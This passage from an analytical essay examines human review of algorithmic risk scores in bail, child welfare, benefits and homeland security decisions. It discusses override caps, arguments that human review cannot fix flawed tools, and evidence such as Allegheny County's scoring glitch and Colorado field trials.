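Pressure without information seems to do little to improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed. Requiring a supervisor's approval can also push decisions in one direction. In the city with the 62 judges, pretrial officers could recommend an override to the judge if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always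 in favor of detention. One possible reason is that a decision carries less personal risk when the algorithm supports it, which Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, considers plausible for bail judges in Kentucky.

The bluntest rule is a cap on the number of overrides. In the earlier example of an office with 1,000 flags, the less accurate worker made 300 overrides and left 280 errors. If the office limited her to 150 and she kept her best ones, 90 of them right, the errors would fall to 170. If she dropped overrides at random, they would fall only to 240. The more accurate worker made 150 overrides and left 170 errors. If a cap made her drop half of her overrides at random, her errors would rise to 185. A cap therefore helps with workers whose precision is below the break-even point, even if they choose badly which overrides to give up, but it can do harm with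 the others.

Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economist Alex Frankel showing that a cap on exceptions is the best policy under some conditions. None of these studies covered an employer that imposed such a cap.

### How to spend a limited number of overrides

A worker with a capped number of overrides has to decide whether to use one on the current case or save it for a later one. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats this as a budgeting problem in which a caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, with probability p, the default recommendation is already best and an override would gain nothing. Otherwise, an override would produce a gain Δ, which she sees before she decides.

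Let V(τ, k) be the largest total benefit she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left. If she overrides now, she collects Δ and faces the remaining τ − 1 periods with k − 1 overrides. If she waits, she faces them with k. She should therefore override only when

Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the value to the worker of keeping the override. This value falls as her remaining budget grows, so a worker with plenty of overrides left can justify using one for a smaller gain.

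The simplest case worth studying has two periods and one override. Suppose overriding gains nothing half the time, and otherwise the gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so large gains are rarer than small ones.

- In the second period she has no reason to save the override, so she uses it on any gain at all. Its expected value then is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- In the first period she should therefore use it only on a gain of at least 0.5.
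- A gain is available half the time, and it reaches 0.5 with probability e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. She uses the override in the first period about 30% of the time.

She can expect a total gain of about 0.80 by following this rule, compared with 0.75 if she used the override on the first gain of any size and 1.00 if there were no cap. The cap makes her choosier but still reduces her expected gain by a fifth, because the caseworker in the model never mistakes a loss for a gain. The usual argument for a cap is that real workers do make that mistake. The model therefore shows how to use a cap well but doesn't justify imposing one. Pokharel and colleagues start from limits that already exist, such as the number of housing places or the amount of deviation managers will tolerate. They think the threshold rule could still hold if the worker had only a rough idea of the gain, but they leave that for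 later work.

Their main theorem is that the size of the gains doesn't affect how often she should override. If every gain were ten times as large, saving an override would also be worth ten times as much, so her choices would stay the same. How often she should override depends instead on how unequal the gains are. If a few cases matter far more than the rest, as when a housing place gets someone out of immediate danger, she should save her overrides for them. In one simulated two-period example with extremely unequal gains, she would use her override in the first period less than 1% of the time. A monthly quota that suits a benefits office could therefore be quite wrong for an intensive-care ward. If unused overrides expire, a worker also has reason to use them on trivial gains near the end of the month.

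Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool and no stated limit on overrides. The researchers reconstructed a default rule by fitting a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household and counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction.

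Overrides tended to vary with openings in transitional housing. In weeks after about four more people than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker sent a household to a shelter against the decision tree's prediction were 19% lower. The odds of an override in the other direction were about 10% higher, though that result is weaker. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than later in the week, and more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in December.

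This fits the model, but as the researchers acknowledge, it would also fit almost any account in which scarcity affects what caseworkers do. Staffing could explain the calendar pattern, for example if difficult cases wait over the weekend for a decision on Monday. Some of the "overrides" may simply be cases the tree predicted badly. The records also don't include what any household gained, so we can't use them to judge whether the caseworkers chose well.

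### Aims the score leaves out

All these studies judge overrides against a single measure, such as tenure or misconduct before trial. A worker pursuing another legitimate aim will look inaccurate on that measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found this among judges in Virginia, where courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison.

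The judges paid attention to the tool's recommendations. Defendants who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and neither incarceration nor reoffending among nonviolent offenders clearly fell.

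Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, while judges have long been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. The tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase was 15 points. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

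An auditor who counted only reoffending would mark leniency toward a 19-year-old as a mistake. The judge could reply that she knew the risk and thought prison was wrong for him anyway. That defense is weaker in the bail study, where the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It also can't excuse every departure from a score. In the Virginia courts where the tool had most influence, judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. An organization that wants to audit overrides fairly should decide beforehand which aims count, and include them in the score or in the list of acceptable reasons. Judges would find it harder to give race than youth as a written reason for leniency.

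Limiting overrides also makes sense only if the output is worth following. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and several other officials about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed so much from the tool that judges saw only a suggestion to seek "additional information" about low- and high-risk defendants, and nothing useful about anyone else. Most of the judges ignored it, and some called it useless or a waste of time. The commission's early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences. Requiring those judges to explain each departure would have added paperwork with little benefit. Under Robodebt, a cap on overrides would have forced compliance officers to let some false debts stand.

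## The case that human review cannot repair a bad system

Supporters of discretion and supporters of caps both assume the system will be used and disagree over how often staff should override it. Other critics object that some of these systems should not be in use at all. Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that governments adopt faulty tools partly because they expect staff to catch the mistakes, which staff mostly can't do.

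### Green's argument

Of the 41 policies Green collected, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. All of them depend on a person being able to recognize a bad output and replace it with a better decision. None requires agencies to test, before they start using a tool, whether their staff can do this.

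Green thinks most of the evidence suggests that human reviewers can't repair a bad system. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Giving employees real discretion doesn't help much either, because people tend to follow wrong outputs and reject right ones. Policies that call for meaningful human input usually require reviewers to understand the tool. But in experiments Green cites, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes. He also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organizations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine.

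There are exceptions. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and about one in ten of the bail judges beat the algorithm. Green's evidence also dates from 2022 or earlier, and he says how far better design could help is an open question. He thinks one promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the output.

Reviewers can also help without helping enough. The more accurate worker in the earlier example cut 200 errors to 170. If the office could tolerate only 50 errors, she could not get it there even by catching every wrong flag, because she also overrode 60 flags that were right. In general, suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs but spoils a share s of the right ones. The final error rate is

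e(1 − c) + s(1 − e).

An agency that launches a tool because "a human checks everything" assumes that c is close to 1 and s is close to 0.

Green next argues that the promise of review leads people to accept bad tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consult COMPAS, the re-arrest tool, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, it has to be good enough to do so, which was the court's original worry. He thinks the court should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

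This is the hardest part of Green's argument to prove. He shows officials defending tools by pointing to human review, but he doesn't show that they would have dropped those tools without it. He adds that even perfect review would not fix a tool whose purpose is unjust, such as one that expands surveillance, and might make the tool harder to oppose. That objection is to the tool's purpose, and people who accept the purpose will still want the review to work.

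### The moral crumple zone

Green also argues that review moves blame from the people who chose a tool to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Unlike the detective, he and the vendors had a say in whether the police used it.

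In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people in the detective's position, who take the blame when an automated system fails although they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Filters in the plant had been clogging for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. When workers tried to clear a blockage, they accidentally cut off the water supply. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks,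 the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they were acting on bad information that resulted from decisions by designers, managers and regulators. Her argument therefore doesn't excuse every operator. She also discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber had done too little to make sure she stayed attentive. The driver deserves some blame, but if most people would stop paying attention after enough uneventful hours in that seat, punishing her will not prevent another crash.

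### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached conclusions close to Green's in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published in September 2025. The paper lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight and, for each, gives a case in which it failed.

Software hands difficult cases to a human only if its designers built in a way to recognize such cases and pass them on. A benefits system that finds a conflict between two income records may pick one without referring the case to a human.

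Some reviewers have little practical power to change a system's output. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

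Reviewers may also not share the policy's goals. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research center in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Relying on such staff to remove bias from a company's software will probably fail.

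The paper's treatment of Robodebt is less convincing. The EDPS writes that staff had the theoretical power to override the debts but that performance goals had distorted their intentions. Colleen Taylor's intentions were fine, but an instruction to ignore evidence in the file stopped her. The EDPS's explanation also seems inconsistent with its own warning that organizations should not make scapegoats of operators. The EDPS chose its cases because oversight failed in them, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often.

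The EDPS's main recommendation is that organizations should not count on reviewers to make up for a defective system. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS would have organizations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

### Homeland Security and the "principal basis"

The US Department of Homeland Security often takes the opposite approach. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo that sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance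 on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

The memo presumes that many law-enforcement uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular tool is not. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not". The department's reason for most of the 46 was that the tool only supported a decision.

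Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a loophole. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity. Her best example is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

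DHS makes a better case for ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The department says in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that officers "review and validate" the outputs and that enforcement decisions depend on a full investigation. If ELITE only extracts addresses, an officer can open the warrant and see whether the address is right. An agent can also check a tower's alert by looking where the tower pointed, but she cannot check what it did not flag.

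Froude argues more generally that nobody can unsee an output, so it always shapes what the person does next. That is probably true, but by that standard nearly every tool would be high-impact, including a search engine, and the memo requires more than some influence. It would be more useful to know how often officers reject ELITE's leads and how many wrong ones they miss, but the inventory entry gives neither figure.

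DHS justifies the exemption by pointing to its human reviewers, but the exemption also frees it from having to train them. The memo requires staff training and human oversight, among other safeguards, only for high-impact tools. DHS may train its officers anyway, but the memo does not require it to prove that their review works.

The reasoning predates the current administration's memo. Just Security, a law and policy site, criticized DHS for using it under the previous rules, when the label was "rights-impacting". The label also gives little guarantee of safeguards. ICE was already using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app that DHS lists as high-impact, before it had finished an impact assessment or set up appeals. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that by July the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards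 for its high-impact tools. It had also downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier account of the tool's risks.

Critics and auditors disagree about how serious these gaps are. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has missed even the administration's minimal standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

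### Putting responsibility above the reviewer

Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would first have to show that using the tool does not violate basic rights, then consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs little judgment and the tool is trustworthy, the agency could mostly automate the decision. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the tool only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Green suggests running these experiments first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will use the tool.

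The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve city departments' requests for surveillance technology and discusses each one at an open meeting.

Evaluating a system before adopting it takes time, and the delay can also do harm. Most of the bail judges made worse choices than a simple points system, so a court that spent two years evaluating such a system would detain some of the wrong people in the meantime. The safety of Green's default, which leaves mixed cases to people, depends on how well people already decide them.

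Testing also has to continue after launch, because staff may be careful in an experiment and careless six months later. The EDPS wants outside auditors to check how staff use a system as well as how accurate it is. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a domestic-violence risk tool, in 95% of cases. Officers may have agreed because the advice was good or because they weren't paying attention, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Airport security tests attention more directly, using software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images and records the share that screeners spot. A benefits office could do the same with invented cases, though its staff might find planted errors easier to spot than real ones.

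Somebody then has to act on the results. OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly. The US Department of the Interior (2025) makes its chief AI officer responsible for tracking such tools and for setting up an independent review before the department accepts their risks. Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, to develop Vera, an online tool that helps an organization map who is responsible for what and find "responsibility vacuums", where nobody is responsible.

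Appointing an official to oversee AI does not ensure that she will use her power to protect anyone. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a revised Homeland Security directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. The waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's rule that agencies publish waivers of safeguards for high-impact AI presumably applies.

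A manager who championed a tool will also be reluctant to switch it off. An organization could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what error rate triggers a suspension and requiring someone outside the manager's department to approve any exception.

### The person flagged today

Defenders of frontline review reply that none of this helps a person the system has just wrongly flagged. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, which might well be good enough to pass Green's tests. Every month, 200 people get a wrong decision. If auditors check 400 random cases, they will find about eight of them. The audit gives the manager a good estimate of the error rate but does nothing for the other 192 people. The EDPS concedes this limit of sampling and adds that the harm may already have happened by the time auditors find an error.

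Some errors will not show up in an audit. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, list attention to individual circumstances among the reasons for human oversight, along with correcting errors and having someone to hold accountable. They give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home. An auditor who compared the grade with the exam paper would find nothing wrong.

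Appeals can help, but Green points out that people must request them after they have already been harmed, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. A caseworker who can correct the decision while the person is still at her desk avoids that problem. Green would keep caseworkers in this role, and he explicitly rejects letting algorithms run unsupervised. He and the defenders of review mainly disagree about whether an agency may rely on this kind of review when it decides to adopt the tool.

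A cautious agency would judge the tool as if nobody would catch its errors, while still letting staff correct the ones they see. That standard would be too strict for a task like address extraction, where even frequent mistakes may do little harm if an officer can check each result in seconds. An agency could instead rely on review only to the extent that tests show it works. If the tests show that staff catch 45% of wrong flags, the agency knows at launch that they will miss the other 55%, and its leaders, rather than the caseworker, should be responsible for those.

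## Whether caseworkers notice wrong scores

How far an agency can rely on its reviewers depends partly on whether they still reach the right decision when a score is wrong. Researchers can seldom test this in a real workplace, because it would be unethical to show false scores to staff who are handling reports of child abuse. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused such staff to see false scores.

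### A glitch in Allegheny County

Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. In its first version, one model estimated each child's chance of entering foster care within two years, and another estimated the chance of a new report about the child. The software converted both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software flagged the report as "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

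De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that when the software looked up a family's history during a call, some database queries returned zero instead of the correct positive number. A family with several earlier reports could therefore look like a family with none. The researchers later obtained scores recalculated from the correct records, so they could compare the score each screener saw with the one she should have seen.

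A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 10,946 scored reports between August 2016 and December 2017 in which screeners had a real choice. The fault made the displayed score too low in 53% of them and too high in 24%, and the score was correct in only 22%. Only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points, but the fault removed the mandatory flag from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried it and wrongly added one to 41 others.

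Among cases displaying a score from 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been similar. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory flag about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

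The investigators' findings support these choices. Among investigated cases in the same band of scores, investigators offered services in more than half of those scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners did much less to correct scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied the same glitch with data up to July 2018. They compared reports that displayed the same score and had similar allegations. Screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high. One possible reason is that they worried more about missing an abused child than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

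The results look worse where the software wrongly required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who counted each child separately, found that staff closed 43% of wrongly flagged cases without an investigation, only slightly more than the 34% they closed among all flagged cases. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias, because wrongly flagged reports seemed more likely than similar reports to be investigated and less likely to lead to services. But there were only 41 such reports, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

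### Correcting cases without finding the fault

The glitch resembles a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes some cases and leaves similar ones alone, but the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of an error from the other facts about a case, presumably because the software had more records to lose when a family had a long history. Families whose scores were too low were also more likely to receive services than other families with the same corrected score, so they may have been in more danger than the corrected score suggested. The screeners could have been responding to that danger.

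The screeners also may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A screener who read the family's file and ignored the displayed score would have produced much the same pattern. The screeners probably didn't ignore the tool completely, since their decisions changed when it arrived. The share of reports they investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that would have deserved a mandatory flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Yet most of the reports that deserved the flag never displayed it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that many of these still displayed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to families' histories in general.

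According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. They compensated for it anyway, which helped many of the children whose cases they handled but did not alert the county that the software needed repair. If the county had tracked how often screeners investigated families with low scores, and what investigators found, it might have discovered the problem sooner.

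In these studies, a "wrong" score was one that differed from the model's own corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a child. Errors from missing records are among the easier ones for staff to catch, because the screeners could open a database that held the right records. Colleen Taylor had the same advantage when she found a payslip that disproved a debt. When the software has the right records and still makes a bad prediction, the file may contain no sign of the error.

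De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the call and the database was a key reason for the screeners' success. They suggest it also helped that many screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and that the tool displayed only a number, without the facts behind it. Displaying those facts might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the database.

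Cheng and Chouldechova tested the idea about experience. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced, with 16 juniors who started afterward and 49 temporary staff. For reports without a mandatory flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points among senior screeners and temporary staff, and 15 among juniors. Experience with the old process made no detectable difference to these corrections, although juniors' decisions followed the displayed score slightly more closely overall. The juniors may still have benefited from the seniors' experience, since they worked in the same office under the same supervisors.

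### How staff decisions affected Black and white families

Disagreeing with the tool also changed which families the county investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the hotline's decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child scoring 15 or more. The rule would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

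How much staff appear to have narrowed the gap depends on what their decisions are compared with. The cutoff of 15 gives nearly the widest gap of any cutoff between 10 and 20, although staff decisions had a smaller gap than the rule at every cutoff in that range. Before the tool was introduced, the gap was 11 points. Fogliato and colleagues, who counted reports rather than children, found a gap of about 9 points both before and after its introduction. Staff therefore seem to have prevented the tool from widening the gap, but there is little evidence that the tool helped them narrow it. The pattern for poverty was similar. Following the scores would have meant investigating 65% of reports from poorer neighborhoods and 54% of the others, while staff investigated 58% and 57%.

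Cheng and colleagues interviewed and observed 13 staff members in 2021 to find out why they disagreed with the tool. Many thought it scored families too high for having used public services, which leave records that private therapists do not. In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child in juvenile custody. The family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in the state's care and an investigation would achieve nothing. Another scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and untreated dental problems.

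A narrower racial gap does not prove that the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted foster care and new reports, the outcomes it was designed to predict, more accurately than staff did. They argue that staff were pursuing different aims, such as a child's immediate safety. Foster care and new reports also depend on what officials and callers choose to do, so they measure harm poorly, and less well than hospital records do.

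### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county that used hospital records. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. A random draw determined whether the team could see a family's risk scores, and this normally stayed the same if someone reported the family again. The scores, from 1 to 20, predicted foster care from past records. Teams did not have to use them, but they mentioned a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

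Children whose scores were available went on to have fewer hospital visits for injuries. They averaged 0.15 visits each, 29% fewer than the 0.21 average for children whose scores were not available. This result comes from the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year, because the researchers had too few months of hospital data on the others. They had not specified this restriction in advance, but they report that the main results also hold for the full sample. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 50%. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID, which the tool should not affect, did not change, so it is less likely that families were avoiding hospitals.

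The teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so simply following the score does not explain these results. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to the new allegation, to every child in the report and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams a quick summary of a family's history and left them freer to consider what the caller had just reported. The teams also seem to have recognized some misleading scores, since they identified some children with high scores who went on to suffer little harm.

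The trial did not directly test whether the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because it had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result the algorithm could have achieved. The teams with scores compared well with that estimate on harm to children, but the estimate is imprecise. The trial is therefore good evidence that the scores improved the teams' decisions, but much weaker evidence that the teams outperformed the algorithm.

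### Teams that explained the score away

A similar tool seems to have had much less influence in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the score. The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), and only two decisions that changed after a team saw the score.

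Both changes increased scrutiny. One team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered the child's unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. The other had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, it alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the report with it.

When a score matched a team's own view, the team accepted it and moved on. Teams largely ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted their view, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some reasons were sound, such as that the tool did not consider the new allegation and so could miss a recent divorce or a fresh injury. Others were guesses. Some caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but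 this tool did not use criminal records.

The teams questioned only the scores they disagreed with, which is a poor way to find wrong ones. A team that does this will find reasons to reject many correct scores, and it won't look for errors in scores that support its own mistakes. The transcripts can't show how often either happened, because nobody established which scores were right.

The lack of a clear link between scores and decisions is also fairly weak evidence, because the study covered so few reports. A score ten points higher could go with anything from about 60% lower to about 80% higher odds of an investigation. Eiermann and colleagues also recorded these meetings soon after the tool was introduced, when some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials, and the county has since updated the tool. A larger randomized trial there found that teams with access to the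 score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

The two Colorado studies are compatible. In both counties, teams rarely treated a high score as an instruction. In the county with hospital records, children still benefited, perhaps because the score changed what the teams discussed. Eiermann and colleagues looked for changed decisions, so they might not have detected that kind of benefit.

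### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance fraud findings allow a rough comparison of decisions made with and without staff involvement. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began operating in 2013, looked for conflicts between claimants' and employers' records and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an employee examining the case. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 22,427 of these computer-only findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. It also reviewed 14,454 findings in which staff had played some part, and reversed 47.5% of them.

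The cases that reached staff may have been different from the start, so the figures don't establish that staff cut the error rate in half. For example, a claimant who answered the agency's questions may have been more likely to get an employee's attention than one who never saw them. The figures also cover only findings of fraud, so they leave out cases in which an employee looked at a flag and cleared the claimant.

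Suppose staff examined 100 flagged claims, let every true case of fraud stand, and still got 47.5% of their findings wrong. If 93 of the flags were wrong, staff must have cleared about 87 of those. If only 50 were wrong, staff must have cleared about 5. Michigan's figures therefore fit equally well with staff catching 93% of the wrong flags or 10% of them. To measure the effect of review, the agency would have had to send a random selection of flags to staff and compare the results with the rest.

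Employees had a part in nearly 6,900 findings that the agency later reversed, so "some staff involvement" was not enough to protect claimants. This is alarming regardless of how the cases reached staff.

### When people and software do better together

Experiments avoid Michigan's problem because researchers can control who sees which output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It typically did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, while results were more promising on tasks that involved creating something.

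These experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved greatly since then and probably outperforms people at more tasks, so people working with AI may now do worse than AI alone more often.

Some arithmetic shows why combining two judgments is hard. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a caseworker is wrong in 20, for unrelated reasons. Then:

- both are wrong in 2 cases
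- only the tool is wrong in 8
- only the caseworker is wrong in 18
- both are right in 72

The caseworker and the tool disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 18 of those, or 69%. If the caseworker always keeps to her own view, the office makes 20 errors. If she always follows the tool, it makes 10. To do better than the tool, she has to recognize which disagreements she is right about.

Her judgment is still valuable, because the 26 disagreements contain 8 of the tool's 10 errors. If a second person re-examined only those cases and got 90% of them right, the office would make about 5 errors in all, including the 2 that nobody noticed. This would reduce errors compared with using the tool alone as long as the second person was right more than 69% of the time.

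Whether a caseworker notices a wrong score depends on whether she has information the tool didn't use. If she sees only the records the tool used, she will tend to make the same mistakes and disagree with fewer of its wrong scores. Allegheny's screeners could hear the caller and open the database. When a tool can also read a written account of the call, staff have less information that it lacks, but they could get more by asking the caller further questions or contacting someone else who knows the family.

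It also helps if the caseworker records her judgment before she sees the score. Suppose she sees the score first and defers to it in 4 of the 8 cases where she would have been right. Those errors don't appear as disagreements, so the second person never sees them. A recorded first judgment also lets a manager measure how often caseworkers change their minds after seeing the score, and whether the changes are improvements.

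Caseworkers who make a decision before seeing the score may then defend that decision. Douglas County told its teams to complete an initial assessment before looking at the score, and they seldom changed it afterward. In Grimon and Mills's trial, in another county, the team heard the full account of the call, then saw the score, and only then deliberated. That order may have made the score more useful, but the counties also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show which order is better. Evidence from Allegheny doesn't show this either, because accounts of its procedure conflict. Cheng and Chouldechova say screeners saw the score before making a recommendation, while Cheng and colleagues say they saw it afterward. Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in which people made a decision before seeing the software's advice.

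An office could get most of the benefit of both orders by having the caseworker record her judgment first, then giving any disagreement with the software to a colleague, who would have no earlier decision to defend. Ideally, the colleague should see the evidence for each view before learning which one came from the software.

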